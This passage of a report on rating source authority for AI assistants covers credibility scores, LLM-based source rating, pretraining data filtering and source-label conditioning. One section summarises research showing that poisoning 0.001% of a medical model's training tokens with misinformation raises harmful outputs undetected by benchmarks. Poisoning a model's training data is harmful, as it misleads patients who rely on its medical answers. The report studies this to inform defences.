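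Lin and colleagues estimated the missing ratings from the available ones and extracted the factor that the sets of ratings had in common, which explained 68% of the variation. Science Feedback's *Consensus Credibility Scores* takes a simple average of many published lists and covers 24,118 domains in more than 100 countries. Averaging reduces the effect of any one rater's quirks, but it preserves any bias that all the raters share.

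### Professional bodies, medical evidence and citations

A clinic's website could meet every standard of good journalism and still publish an outdated rule about chest pain, so for medicine a builder might start with sites that professional societies recommend. Google's raters treat such recommendations as strong evidence of a good reputation. This approach draws on expertise, but societies recommend few sites and may favour their own members or sponsors. Someone also has to decide which societies count, because anyone can found one with an official-sounding name.

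An evidence grade rates the support for a claim, whoever publishes it. Under GRADE, a system that many guideline writers use, reviewers rate their certainty in a body of evidence as high, moderate, low or very low. Evidence from randomised trials starts at high, and evidence from observational studies usually starts at low. Reviewers then lower the grade for problems such as biased methods, inconsistent results or small samples. A grade for the 15-minute rule would have shown how well the evidence supported the threshold, whether the NHS or an insurer had printed it. But grading takes specialists a long time, and no one has graded the evidence for most questions people ask an assistant. Companies can also distort the evidence by publishing only their favourable trials, though reviewers look for signs of this.

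Citation counts take much less work to collect. They measure how much attention a paper gets from other researchers. They cover journals well and patient information badly, and authors can inflate them by citing themselves and each other. Researchers also cite papers to reject them. The 1998 Lancet paper that suggested a link between the MMR vaccine and autism has more than a thousand citations, although the journal retracted it in 2010.

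### Scores from language models

A language model can rate a site in seconds. *Accuracy and Political Bias of News Source Credibility Ratings* (Yang and Menczer, 2023, revised 2025) tested nine 2024 models from OpenAI, Google and Meta by giving them the domain names of 7,523 news sites and asking them to rate each site's credibility from 0 to 1. On average, the models' rankings had a correlation of 0.79 with each other, but only 0.50 with those of human experts.

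The models' agreement is weaker evidence than nine independent opinions would be, because the models share much of their training text. Yang and Menczer suspect that the models summarise descriptions of each site from that text. If so, someone could improve a site's score by publishing many fake reviews of it online.

Only 41% of the sites got a score from all nine models. Larger models more often declined to rate obscure sites, and smaller ones made more mistakes. Five of the nine mistook aldf.com, the American Lyme Disease Foundation's website, for the Animal Legal Defense Fund's. An assistant that made this mistake would judge a source on Lyme disease by the reputation of an unrelated organization.

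Loru and colleagues gave three models of the same generation the text of 2,302 homepages. The models flagged 85% to 97% of the sites that NewsGuard considers unreliable, but GPT-4o mini also flagged 33% of the reliable ones. It flagged 75% of the outlets in MBFC's middle tier as unreliable, and Llama 3.1 flagged 66%. Scores like these might help a builder remove the worst sites, but they are a poor guide to the large group in the middle.

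Newer models still have trouble rating sources. When Kondrup and colleagues gave GPT-5-mini only a domain name, its mean error was 0.162, hardly better than guessing the average. Web search reduced the error to 0.158 and cut refusals from 20–40% of sites to about 5%. Eldifrawi and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 chose the right one of MBFC's three tiers 56–59% of the time, compared with about 33% for random guessing.

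*News Credibility Assessment by LLMs and Humans* (Wenzel Neves, Jakob and Schmitt, 2026) reports better results. Three openly available models rated 47 American and German outlets, all prominent enough to appear in opinion surveys, and their ratings aligned closely with MBFC's. But one model named MBFC or AllSides, a site that rates political bias, in 1.8% of its explanations, so it may have been recalling published ratings, which a small clinic would not have.

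A model's ratings of sources don't always match how it uses them. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) tested 13 models on 15 contrasts between sources, such as a newspaper against a private individual. In 38 of the 195 combinations, the model rated one kind of source more credible when asked directly, but its answers favoured the other when the two gave conflicting facts. A builder who collects scores from a model should therefore apply them explicitly rather than assume that the model will act on them.

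### Sites, authors, pages and claims

Most of these measures score whole sites because rating individual pages takes too long. *The Role of Search Engines in the Amplification and Suppression* (2025) calls page-level rating infeasible for studies that involve millions of addresses. Lin and colleagues accept that a site's content is rarely if ever of uniform quality. For example, poor sites often reprint Associated Press stories, and a site score gives those stories the same low rating as the rest of the site.

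Site scores are least useful on large platforms. NewsGuard doesn't score Facebook as a whole, and one score for youtube.com would cover both cardiologists and people selling supplements. Scoring individual authors works better there, but many authors use aliases or share a name with someone else.

Raters can be most precise about single claims. Fetzer (2023) reports in *Fact checkers tend to agree on validity of news claims, researchers say* that Penn State researchers found general agreement among four fact-checking organisations. But fact-checkers can examine only a small fraction of what people publish each day. Science Feedback turns some fact-checks into site scores by subtracting points for each misleading page and adding them for each credible one. It then divides the result by the site's monthly visitors, since popular sites attract more checks.

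A builder could combine these units by scoring sites by default, scoring individual authors on platforms, and reserving claim-by-claim review for high-stakes questions, such as when to call an ambulance.

Authority also has to be specific to a topic. The *General Guidelines* point out that people may go to a site for humorous videos even though it is untrustworthy on finance. Many published scores don't vary by topic. Science Feedback, for example, gives the maximum score to every university in the 2023 Shanghai ranking, although a university that is strong in physics may have no medical school.

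A measure of one kind of credibility can be a poor substitute for a measure of another. A site that passes a phishing check, for example, can still give dangerous medical advice. Kondrup and colleagues showed the problem using labels for 662,575 domains, most of them from lists of phishing and legitimate sites, with smaller groups for malware, misinformation and crowd-sourced ratings. A model trained only on the misinformation labels classified 47% of a mixed test set correctly, no better than chance, while one trained on all the labels classified 77% correctly.

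Scoring each domain separately for each topic would fix this in principle. But with 20 topics, the 11,520 domains would need 230,400 ratings, and experts would have little evidence for most of them.

### When authorities are wrong or disagree

Authorities have given harmful advice on subjects where people have good reason to rely on them. In 2000 the American Academy of Pediatrics advised parents of children at high risk of allergies to withhold peanuts until the age of three. It dropped the advice in 2008, and in 2015 a randomised trial found that eating peanuts from infancy reduced peanut allergy by about 80%. An assistant that deferred to medical authority in 2005 would have confidently given parents the wrong answer. It would also have given less weight to researchers who doubted the rule, since few of them had the Academy's standing. If most people get their medical information from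 assistants, weighting sources by authority could both repeat mistakes and delay their correction.

Comparing dates helps only after an authority has changed its advice. An assistant that compared review dates would prefer the NHS's current page on chest pain to the HSE's older one, but in 2005 the peanut advice was still up to date. An evidence grade would have been more useful, because it would have shown that the advice rested largely on expert opinion. Builders should therefore record the strength of the evidence for a claim separately from the standing of its publisher.

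Scores for whole sites need dates too, because sites get better or worse. Eldifrawi and colleagues give full weight to articles from a site's most recent year, half to those from the year before, a third to those from the year before that, and so on. This raised their method's agreement with MBFC's tiers from 83% to 88%. The weighting also made scores unstable for sites with few articles. For example, they had five articles from act.tv, and the one from 2025 counted ten times as much as each of the four from 2016. The method misjudged the 2025 article and put the whole site in the wrong tier.

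Authorities in different countries can also disagree even when their advice is up to date. The US Preventive Services Task Force recommends a mammogram every two years from age 40, while the NHS invites women every three years from about 50. An assistant should tell a 45-year-old woman what applies where she lives and mention that experts elsewhere have reached a different conclusion.

But showing disagreement works only if the builder can recognise it. An assistant would mislead people if it presented the HSE's outdated 15-minute rule as a rival to the NHS's current advice. The builder also has to decide whose disagreement counts, or a supplement shop's claims could make a settled question look disputed. That decision requires judging authority, so showing disagreement can't replace that judgement.

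Patients sometimes know things about an illness before medical authorities do. In the spring of 2020, people who were still ill months after catching Covid described their symptoms online and coined the term "long Covid", while many doctors still expected mild cases to clear up within weeks. Topic-specific scores could give a patient forum high authority on what an illness feels like and low authority on how to treat it, but a single post often covers both.

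### Sites nobody has rated

Google tells its raters that a small site's lack of reputation is neither good nor bad, but a program must still assign an unrated site a score, and both 1 and 0 can be misleading. Lin and colleagues included the Iffy index, a list of 1,388 unreliable sites, and gave every site not on the list a score of 1. As a result, whatdoesitmean.com got a perfect score, although MBFC gave it 0.11 and the fact-checkers gave it 0. Scoring every unrated site at 0 would instead give a good new clinic's site the same score as a fraudulent one.

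A middling score with a wide margin of uncertainty better reflects what is known. The assistant could then use the clinic's site for its opening hours but require a source with an established record for advice on chest pain. This protects users but gives a small site with excellent medical advice little chance to build a reputation.

Eldifrawi and colleagues tried to rate sites from their articles alone, without using the sites' names. Language models check each article for false claims, propaganda, political bias and misleading headlines, and a simple set of rules uses the results to assign each site to one of MBFC's three tiers. The method was right 92% of the time on 60 sites, half of them entirely new, whose articles had appeared after the main model's release.

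The method needs enough articles from a site to rate it reliably. It rated Fox News as highly credible from one neutral, accurate article, whereas MBFC puts the outlet in its lowest tier. In one test, it made no errors on sites with eight or more articles. However, a fraudster could copy eight good articles before publishing anything false. The method also checks facts against Google search results, so its ratings depend partly on which sources Google treats as trustworthy.

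Missing ratings are a particular problem for small countries. *Brand-as-Memory* (2026) describes MBFC's ratings as contested and centred on English-language media. In the Icelandic study of a public information service, Einarsson and colleagues found that the model never cited RÚV, the public broadcaster and the country's most widely used news source, in 287 answers from web searches. They don't attribute this to missing ratings, but a builder who relied on English-language lists might have no RÚV score to use in correcting the omission.

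### Charges of political bias

U.S. Republican officials accuse NewsGuard of using its ratings against conservative media. In November 2024 Brendan Carr, who became chairman of the Federal Communications Commission two months later, called NewsGuard part of a "censorship cartel" in a letter to large technology companies. NewsGuard says it is strictly nonpartisan and has investors and leaders from across the political spectrum.

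Agreement between rating sets shows that the raters apply similar standards, but people who shared a political outlook might also agree, so it doesn't settle the dispute. To rule out bias, researchers would need a measure of each outlet's accuracy that both sides accepted, and no such measure covers thousands of sites.

The evidence of bias in models' scores is clearer. Loru and colleagues found that all three of their models wrongly called reliable outlets unreliable much more often when the outlets leaned right. In Yang and Menczer's tests, seven of the nine models favoured left-leaning sites relative to the experts' scores. Both studies used expert ratings as the standard, so they would miss any bias the models shared with the experts. Wenzel Neves and colleagues also compared models with public opinion. The models' ratings of American outlets were closest to the views of the centre-left,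 while the pattern for German outlets was more mixed.

Instructions can reduce this bias. When Yang and Menczer told the models to identify as political independents, the number of models that significantly favoured left-leaning sites fell from seven to four, and the models' scores moved closer to the experts'. A builder who uses human ratings could publish the score on each criterion, so a conservative outlet could see whether it had lost points for false claims or for failing to label its opinion pieces.

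Some people object to an AI company choosing trustworthy sources at all. Einarsson and colleagues mention the lighter alternative of letting users limit the domains an assistant draws on. This would suit someone who wants political news from particular outlets, but someone with chest pain is unlikely to know which medical sites to choose.

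## Selecting and weighting sources in pretraining data

A developer with a good measure of source authority could use it to decide which text to include in pretraining. Developers already often discard more than 90% of the text from a web crawl and choose how many times to train on the rest. But they base these decisions mainly on links, writing style and legal risk, which only partly overlap with a publisher's reliability on a topic. A page such as the NHS's advice on chest pain has to get through several steps before a model is trained on it, and its source matters at only some of them.

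### Getting into the crawl

Many developers start from the archives of Common Crawl. Its crawler fetches about three billion pages per cycle, which leaves out most of the web, so it gives priority to sites with high harmonic centrality, a measure of how close a site is to all the others. It also considers PageRank. A site's harmonic centrality is calculated by finding the shortest path to it from every other site, dividing 1 by the number of links on each path, and adding up the results. If 1,000 sites link directly to a hospital and another 10,000 reach it in two steps, those sites contribute 1,000 + 5,000 = 6,000 to its score. A single link from a well-connected site can raise the score more than dozens of links from isolated ones, because every site that links to the well-connected one is then at most two steps from the hospital.

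Common Crawl visits high-scoring sites more often, which puts more of their pages into its archives and potentially into training data. *How SEOs Are Using Common Crawl's Web Graph Data for AI Ranking* (Burns, 2026) lists Facebook, Google, YouTube and Wikipedia at the top of the ranking. The NHS should also rank high because many organisations link to it. But the ranking doesn't account for topic, and a small specialist clinic with few links may hardly appear.

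These gaps affect many models. *Training Data for the Price of a Sandwich* (Baack, 2024) found that 64% of 47 language models used at least one filtered version of Common Crawl. Common Crawl's main crawl engineer told Baack that it is "absolutely not true" that the archive contains the entire web. *A Critical Analysis of the Largest Source for Generative AI Training Data* (Baack, 2024) found little sign that developers consider the implications of relying on Common Crawl.

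Common Crawl also truncates long files. Until March 2025 the limit was one mebibyte, or about a million characters of plain text, and it is now five. The NHS page is far shorter than that, but a clinical guideline PDF with figures and tables can exceed the limit, and a PDF missing its final part often won't open. Some of the most authoritative documents in medicine may therefore drop out of pretraining data because of their size.

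### Blocklists and licences

Developers next remove pages from blocklisted web addresses. This step can exclude a page because of who published it. A list of unreliable health sites would be easy to add, but the lists in common use target pornography, malware and similar material.

C4, a dataset that Google made from Common Crawl in 2019, shows that filtering pretraining data can have little to do with reliability. Google removed every page that contained a word from a list of obscene terms. The list includes "vulva", so the filter would exclude a hospital's page on vulval cancer. But a Washington Post analysis in 2023 found that C4's 65th-largest source was RT, a Russian state broadcaster that NewsGuard rates as unreliable.

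*MixtureVitae* (Nguyen, May and colleagues, 2025) sorts its sources more carefully, but by copyright. The dataset contains 211 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) in three tiers. Tier 1 contains text that is in the public domain or has an explicit open licence, Tier 2 contains code from collections of openly licensed software, and Tier 3 contains government and civic publications. The tiers track the licence and the legal risk of reusing the text, although they resemble a scale of credibility, so an unreliable health blog with a Creative Commons licence would qualify for Tier 1, while a health ministry's advice could be in Tier 3.

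Nguyen and colleagues do favour authoritative publishers in some of their choices. They include medical papers from PubMed and use a list of government and international domains to select web pages. A model with 1.7 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts, did clearly better when trained on this dataset than on other openly licensed ones, and came close to the results from two leading datasets that aren't restricted to open licences. But the dataset also contains a lot of synthetic text that demonstrates reasoning and how to follow instructions. Nguyen and colleagues credit that text for the model's lead in mathematics and code, and it may explain much of the rest of its lead.

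### Copies and old versions

Common Crawl publishes new archives throughout the year, and a popular page can appear in dozens of them. Whether this gives the page more influence depends on deduplication, the removal of repeated text. If developers deduplicate all the archives together, only one copy remains and frequent crawling makes no difference. If they deduplicate each archive separately, the training data may include a copy from every archive that contains the page.

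When the AI company Hugging Face built FineWeb, a dataset of 15 trillion tokens from 96 archives, it tried deduplicating all the archives together and deduplicating each one separately. Deduplicating them together produced worse models. In one old archive, the 10% of text that this method kept was worse training material than the 90% it removed. Pages that stay online and are crawled repeatedly are apparently better, on average, than pages that appear once. Hugging Face therefore deduplicated each archive separately, which unintentionally gives extra weight to long-lived, well-connected sites. Nguyen and colleagues cite this experience as a reason for leaving near-duplicates, such as differently formatted copies of a Wikipedia article, in their own dataset.

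This policy creates a problem for the chest pain page. Archives from before the NHS revised the page can contain the 15-minute rule, while later ones can contain the current advice at the same address. Reprints on other sites add more copies of the old rule. Standard deduplication tools compare the wording of pages and don't check which copy is the newest or which came from the original publisher, so even a developer who kept only one version might keep the wrong one.

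### What quality classifiers reward

Developers then score the remaining pages with a quality classifier. For FineWeb-Edu, released in 2024, Hugging Face had the language model Llama 3 rate the educational value of about 460,000 pages from 0 to 5, then trained a small classifier to imitate the ratings. Keeping only pages that scored at least 3 reduced FineWeb from 15 trillion tokens to 1.3 trillion. This raised a small test model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, from 33% to 37%.

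Llama 3 gave points for clear, coherent pages that would suit teaching at primary and grade school level. Hugging Face chose that level to stop highly technical pages from dominating. The model rated each page's text without information about its publisher, so the 15-minute rule would score about the same on AXA Health's site as on the NHS's. A clinical guideline full of dosages and evidence grades might score lower than a supplement company's friendly explanation of how the heart works. Educational style is a reasonable guide to what helps a model learn, but it doesn't establish that a page is accurate.

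DataComp-LM (DCLM), also from 2024, defined quality by training a classifier to distinguish random web pages from two kinds of good text: answers to instructions, mostly written by GPT-4, and popular posts from a Reddit forum where people explain things in simple terms. DCLM kept the 10% of pages that most resembled the good text. These examples produced better models than examples from Wikipedia, which many people would consider more authoritative. Under Google's procedure for human raters, by contrast, medical advice from an anonymous Reddit user would probably get a Low rating.

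DCLM's filtering also came up in the Google antitrust case. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Plaintiffs' Remedies Proposed Findings of Fact* (2025), which sets out the plaintiffs' version of the evidence, reports that the project kept only 0.14% of its Common Crawl text. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia repeats the figure without naming the project. The figure appears to have a misplaced decimal point, since DCLM's own totals, 3.8 trillion tokens out of 240 trillion, come to about 1.6%.

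In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan and colleagues (2022) tested whether a classifier of this kind favours reliable publishers by reconstructing the filter that OpenAI had used for GPT-3. The filter's scores did not correspond to the factual reliability of news sources, and it gave higher scores to student newspapers from wealthier, better educated and more urban areas. Newer filters are trained on different examples, but they also score a page by its text.

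Newer methods can separate style from source even further. Nemotron-CC, which NVIDIA released at the end of 2024, combines several classifiers and uses a language model to rewrite low-scoring pages in the style of Wikipedia. A forum post claiming that chest pain is harmless if it passes within 15 minutes could then read like an encyclopedia entry, with no trace of who posted it. The dataset that Nguyen and colleagues built includes rephrased text from Nemotron-CC.

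### Shares and repetition

Once they have chosen the text, developers set the data mixture. The number of times the model reads a source, or makes a pass over it, follows from the source's share:

passes over a source = (share of the mixture × total training tokens) ÷ tokens in the source

Suppose a developer plans to train a model on 10 trillion tokens (an invented figure) and has two kinds of health text, clinical guidelines and forum posts.

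| Source | Tokens available | Share of mixture | Tokens the model reads | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical guidelines | 5 billion | 0.2% | 20 billion | 4 |
| Health forums | 200 billion | 2% | 200 billion | 1 |

The developer has favoured the guidelines by training the model on each of them four times and on each forum post only once. Forums still outweigh guidelines ten to one because there is so much more forum text to begin with. A company using this mixture could truthfully say that it "upweights" medical guidelines.

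Raising the guidelines to 2% would take 40 passes, and repetition has diminishing returns. Muennighoff and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, found that up to about four passes over a dataset are nearly as good as the same amount of fresh text. They also fitted a formula to the decline after that. If a dataset has U tokens and the model reads it R more times after the first pass, the result is worth about this much fresh text:

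U + 15.4 × U × (1 − e^(−R/15.4))

With U at 5 billion, four passes are worth about 18.6 billion fresh tokens and 40 passes about 76 billion. No amount of repetition would be worth more than about 82 billion. The formula describes repeating a whole dataset, so it applies only roughly to one source in a mixture. Still, it suggests that the developer can't make the guidelines match 200 billion tokens of forum posts just by repeating them.

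Cutting the forums to 0.2% of the mixture works better in theory. The model would train on 20 billion tokens of forum posts, the same amount as of guidelines. But the cut would remove nine-tenths of the posts, including many first-hand accounts of the kind that described long Covid before medical authorities did.

Counting tokens can overstate the forums' influence, since much of what people post there is about work, family and the wait for an appointment. The number of passages that address a given question probably matters more. *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal et al., 2023) counted the training documents relevant to each of its trivia questions. The accuracy of one large model, BLOOM, rose from about 25% on questions with around 10 relevant documents to over 55% on those with around 10,000. Copies of the 15-minute rule could therefore matter a great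 deal even if they made up a tiny share of the training mixture.

### What laboratories disclose

OpenAI published the full mixture of training data for GPT-3 in 2020. Filtered Common Crawl text made up 82% of the tokens OpenAI had collected but 60% of the mixture. Training ran for 300 billion tokens, covering less than half of the Common Crawl text but going through Wikipedia about three times. Burns puts Common Crawl's share of GPT-3's training tokens at over 80%, which is closer to its share of the collected tokens than to its share of the mixture.

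Companies have since become less specific. Meta reported in 2024 that about half of the tokens for Llama 3 were general knowledge, and the rest was mathematics and reasoning, code, and text in other languages. These categories don't show how much of the general knowledge came from health agencies or forums. The companies keep better records than they publish. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, Google has an internal "data card" for Gemini's pretraining, and the list of datasets takes up about 55 pages of a trial exhibit.

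Since August 2025, European Union law has required companies releasing new general-purpose models there to publish a summary of their training data. In the European Commission's template, large companies list the top 10% of the web domains they scraped, ranked by amount of content. A cardiology society could use this list to check whether a developer had scraped much of its site, but not to find out how often the developer trained the model on that text, because the template doesn't include mixture weights.

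Ai2, a nonprofit research institute, publishes the complete training data for its Olmo models, so outsiders can check exactly how much weight each site received. For Olmo 3, released in November 2025, it sorted web pages by topic and quality classifier score, dropped the lowest-scoring pages and repeated the highest-scoring ones. The weights depend on the text, not on the publisher's standing. Nguyen and colleagues, who also document their data, apply no weighting at this stage and sample uniformly from their 211 billion tokens to train on 300 billion, which gives every source about 1.4 passes.

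### Google's Common Corpus

The antitrust case revealed unusual detail about the pretraining data of Google, which already rates web pages for its search engine. The US District Court for the District of Columbia found that Google pretrains Gemini on the Google Common Corpus, a large collection of web text. The text comes from Docjoins, a store of public pages that Google's search crawler has visited at least once in recent months. The published opinion omits the number of documents, but it quotes an internal Google document that describes Common Crawl, which has just over three billion, as much smaller.

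Google could use its search signals to weight this text. The plaintiffs' expert Gregory Durrett testified that pages in the corpus have these signals attached. According to a U.S. Department of Justice filing, Google considered using them in pretraining Gemini and received approval to do so. The filing quotes an internal prediction that the signals would help Google "upweight good authoritative pages and downweight the spammy, untrustable ones", a line that Search Engine Roundtable's *Deposition* (2025) traces to an employee's email. The quoted line describes weighting sources by provenance in pretraining, which Google is better placed to do than almost anyone.

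Google may never have acted on the approval, and the employee was only predicting a benefit. Search Engine Roundtable's headline that Google used search signals to train Gemini goes further than the email. In its findings on how companies train language models, the court describes removing spam and duplicates as common practice, but makes no finding on whether Google's search quality or spam scores filter or reweight the corpus.

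Search quality may still influence the corpus indirectly. Google uses quality, popularity and spam scores to decide how often to revisit a page, and Docjoins contains pages from recent visits. The NHS's chest pain page is therefore probably more likely than a spammer's copy to be in Docjoins, and to be up to date. The evidence that Google trains directly on quality signals is stronger for AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results. According to the Justice Department, Google's Phiroze Parakh testified that the company trains the Gemini models used for these summaries on such signals.

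The plaintiffs also argued that Google pretrains Gemini's base models on user data. The court found that Google does not use click and query records in pretraining. Google had considered doing so but decided that the benefits weren't worth the cost. The finding leaves open whether Google uses other search signals, such as a page's links or spam score.

### Effects on medical accuracy

Researchers rarely test how changing only the sources in a model's training data affects its medical answers. The closest experiments select medical text by several criteria at once. In 2025, the company Essential AI released Essential-Web, a dataset of 24 trillion tokens of web text labeled by topic, document type, depth of reasoning and technical correctness. Essential AI used the labels to select medical pages and trained a model on them. The model scored 8.6% higher on medical questions, in relative terms,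 than one trained on the best existing collection of medical web pages.

This suggests that careful selection of medical text helps, though it doesn't separate the effect of reliable publishers from that of clear or detailed writing. A small language model assigned the labels, including the one for technical correctness. Such a model could reject a page that recommends bleach for infections, but it would have much more trouble detecting that the 15-minute rule is outdated.

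In *Medical Large Language Models Are Vulnerable to Data-Poisoning Attacks*, Alber and colleagues (2025) replaced a tiny fraction of a model's training text with medical misinformation. Even when they replaced only 0.001% of the tokens, the model produced harmful medical statements more often than one trained on clean text. The altered model did about as well on standard medical benchmarks, so those tests would not have revealed the problem.

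Such a small fraction can matter because misinformation may be concentrated on a few subjects. In the hypothetical training run of 10 trillion tokens, 0.001% would be 100 million tokens. That is only 0.5% of the number of training tokens from clinical guidelines, but it could easily exceed the number about one vaccine in those guidelines. A developer who checked only the overall share of good medical sources would not detect the problem.

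Alber and colleagues also looked at where existing training data might be vulnerable to tampering. In the Pile, a widely used open dataset, 27% of the mentions of medical concepts they searched for were in parts with little human oversight, chiefly text from Common Crawl. Sources such as PubMed are harder for outsiders to tamper with, which is a reason to favour them even when a web page is equally well written. PubMed can still contain mistaken or outdated research, so favouring it protects against planted text better than against honest error.

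The researchers proposed a further safeguard that works after training. A program compares the medical statements in a model's answers with a database of established relationships, such as which drugs treat which diseases. It caught about 92% of the harmful content in their tests. They tested models without web search and with at most 4 billion parameters, far fewer than today's leading assistants have, so the results can't be used to estimate how often a current assistant would repeat such errors.

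### When publishers withdraw

Many publishers now use robots.txt, a file that tells crawlers which parts of a site they may visit, to keep AI companies out, and developers that agree to comply can't give weight to the excluded text. Common Crawl obeys these files. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre et al., 2024) found that restrictions spread rapidly between 2023 and 2024. By the end of that period, robots.txt rules completely barred crawlers from more than 28% of the most important and actively maintained sources in C4.

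*Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn et al., 2025) found that 60% of reputable news sites barred at least one AI crawler in their robots.txt files, compared with 9% of misinformation sites. Reputable publishers have articles they can sell, while the people who run sites that spread propaganda or promote supplements want as many readers as possible. A developer who respects these files and does nothing else will therefore end up with a less reliable selection of news.

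When a publisher bars crawlers, its old text can also stay in training data without its later corrections. A site that bars crawlers today may still have years of pages in Common Crawl's earlier archives. If the NHS had barred them just before it revised its chest pain page, those archives would contain only the 15-minute rule. The developers of Apertus, a Swiss model released in 2025, applied publishers' current restrictions to older archives too. This respects publishers' wishes more fully and removes outdated pages, but it also removes pages that are still accurate.

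Excluding sites that opt out seems to have a small effect on models' general knowledge and a larger one on their medical knowledge. *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* (Fan et al., 2025) compared models with 1.5 billion parameters trained on web data with and without the sites that had opted out by January 2025. Leaving these sites out made almost no difference to general knowledge, but leaving out major publishers reduced performance in specialised areas such as biomedical research. Common facts appear on many sites, so a model can learn them elsewhere, whereas the details of a clinical trial may be available from only one publisher.

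Google lets publishers opt out of AI training through a control called Google-Extended, but the control covers only part of the company. Bloomberg Law's *Google Can Train Search AI With Web Content After AI Opt-Out* (2025) reports testimony from Eli Collins, a vice president at Google DeepMind, that the control applies to DeepMind's work. Google's search division can still train its own models, including those behind AI Overviews, on the same pages. To prevent this, a publisher has to keep its pages out of Google Search altogether, which few can accept. The plaintiffs in the antitrust case asked for more choice for publishers, but the court refused because the request was unrelated to Google's unlawful conduct.

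Deccan Herald's *Google can train search AI with web content even after opt out* reports that, according to an internal document from August 2024, Google removed 80 billion of 160 billion tokens by filtering out material from publishers who had opted out. That proportion can't be generalized to the whole web, because the set was only about 1% of the size of FineWeb and Google may have selected it from publishers with an unusually strong interest in controlling their work.

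Developers can pay for some of the text they are no longer free to crawl. The court heard that Google and its competitors also pretrain models on data licensed from third parties. A licence for a medical publisher's journals could restore text that an opt-out had removed, and would give the developer a clear record of its source. At 0.2% of the mixture, though, the journals would still supply only a tenth as much text as the forums.

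## Labelling training text with its source

Removing health forums from the training data discards useful first-hand accounts along with the bad advice. A developer can instead keep the posts, put a source label before every document, and let the model learn how forums differ from medical guidelines. Web addresses are the easiest labels because crawlers record them for every page, though developers usually remove them before training.

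The same sentence could enter training in any of these forms:

| Label | What the model reads |
|---|---|
| None | Call an ambulance if chest pain lasts more than 15 minutes. |
| Health service | URL: nhs.uk. Call an ambulance if chest pain lasts more than 15 minutes. |
| Supplement shop (invented) | URL: heartboost.example. Call an ambulance if chest pain lasts more than 15 minutes. |

Without labels, a model has to use one set of predictions for every site, and it tends to predict the more common version of a claim. Labels mean it can learn a different pattern for each site, such as giving the emergency number as 999 after nhs.uk and 911 after heart.org. Developers usually score only its predictions of the document, not of the label, so it learns to use labels without learning to write them.

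The text alone gives some clues to its origin. Li, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Formality is Favored*, trained Llama 2, a model from Meta, on contradictory biographies of 1,000 invented people. The model favoured facts from newspaper-style text over facts from novel-style text 64% of the time, and facts from correctly spelled text over facts from misspelled text 60% of the time. But style can mislead, since a supplement shop can hire a good copywriter, whereas a label identifies the site however well it is written.

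Source labels could make a model learn faster, let people steer its answers, or make its answers rely more on reliable sources. Only the third effect would be weighting by authority, and it has the least evidence.

### Faster learning

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured how much knowledge a model can store when most of its training text is junk. One-eighth of the text described invented people whose details each appeared 100 times. The rest described people from a pool so large that most never appeared twice. The junk cut the useful knowledge the model stored by a factor of 20. When Allen-Zhu and Li put a special token at the start of every useful biography, the reduction shrank to a factor of two, even though the token's meaning was never explained to the model.

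The researchers suggest that domain names would work the same way, because a model could learn on its own which sites are rich in knowledge. Their experiment gave the model a much easier task, since one token marked all the useful text. Also, "useful" text meant repeated text, and the junk wasn't false. By that definition, even the 15-minute rule would have counted as useful, because it has been copied so often.

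Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, tested real domain names on real web pages. They put the domain in front of each document for the first 90% of training and used plain text for the last 10%. A 1.6-billion-parameter model trained this way on 160 billion tokens averaged 56.7% on ten standard tests, compared with 55.7% for one trained without labels. The unlabelled model needed 240 billion tokens to reach 56.7%, so labelling cut the data needed by a third. Gao and colleagues ran each experiment only once but found gains at four model sizes, up to 8 billion parameters, and on three collections of web text.

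They then replaced every domain with a random string, so that en.wikipedia.org might become 7dsjuj3a-olp0. The average score stayed at 56.7%. The names therefore contributed nothing, and the model only needed to see which documents came from the same domain. Gao and colleagues suggest that it may still have learned that some groups were more useful than others. Another possible explanation is that grouping documents makes a large collection easier to learn.

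Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025), in *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, also found a speed-up from full web addresses. Their labelled model performed as well after 60 billion tokens as an unlabelled one did after 100 billion, but only when each test question came with five worked examples. Without examples, the models scored 46.9% and 46.7%. A long prompt probably makes up for the missing label by giving the model more clues to the kind of document it is processing. According to Fan and colleagues' summary, *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025), an experiment with artificial languages, similarly found that labels helped only with long prompts and could do harm with short ones.

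In the same study, labels for topic or educational quality gave no speed-up. A follow-up six months later, *Beyond URLs* (Fan, Hashemi and colleagues, 2025), found that these labels do help if they are detailed enough. The scores below are averages over nine tests for models with 1.5 billion parameters.

| Label in front of each document | Average score (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 46.7 |
| Full web address | 47.7 |
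| Domain only | 47.2 |
| Part of the address after the domain | 46.9 |
| Quality score of 3, 4 or 5 | 46.6 |
| Quality score with two digits | 47.3 |
| Topic and format from a fixed list | 46.7 |
| Topic and format in free wording | 47.3 |
| Five blank tokens, the same every time | 47.1 |

The full address did best, partly because its ending often describes the page. Blank tokens, which contained no information about the source, still produced about 40% of the improvement that the full address did, so the gains may not come entirely from source information. The model seems to have used the blank tokens to track document quality on its own, since its attention to one of them differed between good and poor documents.

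### Steering by label

A label can also go in front of a user's question. Gao and colleagues trace the idea to CTRL, a 2019 model trained with codes such as source domains so that users could choose the kind of text it wrote. Gao's team tested a model trained on labelled text, and it got 54.7% of a set of common-sense questions right with no address in the prompt. The score rose to 60.9% when the prompt started with the address of factmonster.com, a trivia site, and fell to 53.6% with that of 4chan, a forum known for offensive posts. Starting the prompt with Wikipedia's address also made the model's writing much less toxic.

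People can amplify the effect. Fan and colleagues compare the score the model gives each possible next word with and without the label, then exaggerate the difference:

new score = score without label + γ × (score with label − score without label)

If "999" scores 2 without a label and 3 after nhs.uk, setting γ to 1 gives 3, the ordinary effect of the label. Setting it to 1.5, the value Fan and colleagues mostly used, gives 3.5. At 1.5, the results no longer reflect the probabilities the model learned, so they don't measure its confidence. Topic labels steered the output well even in the experiments where they didn't speed up training.

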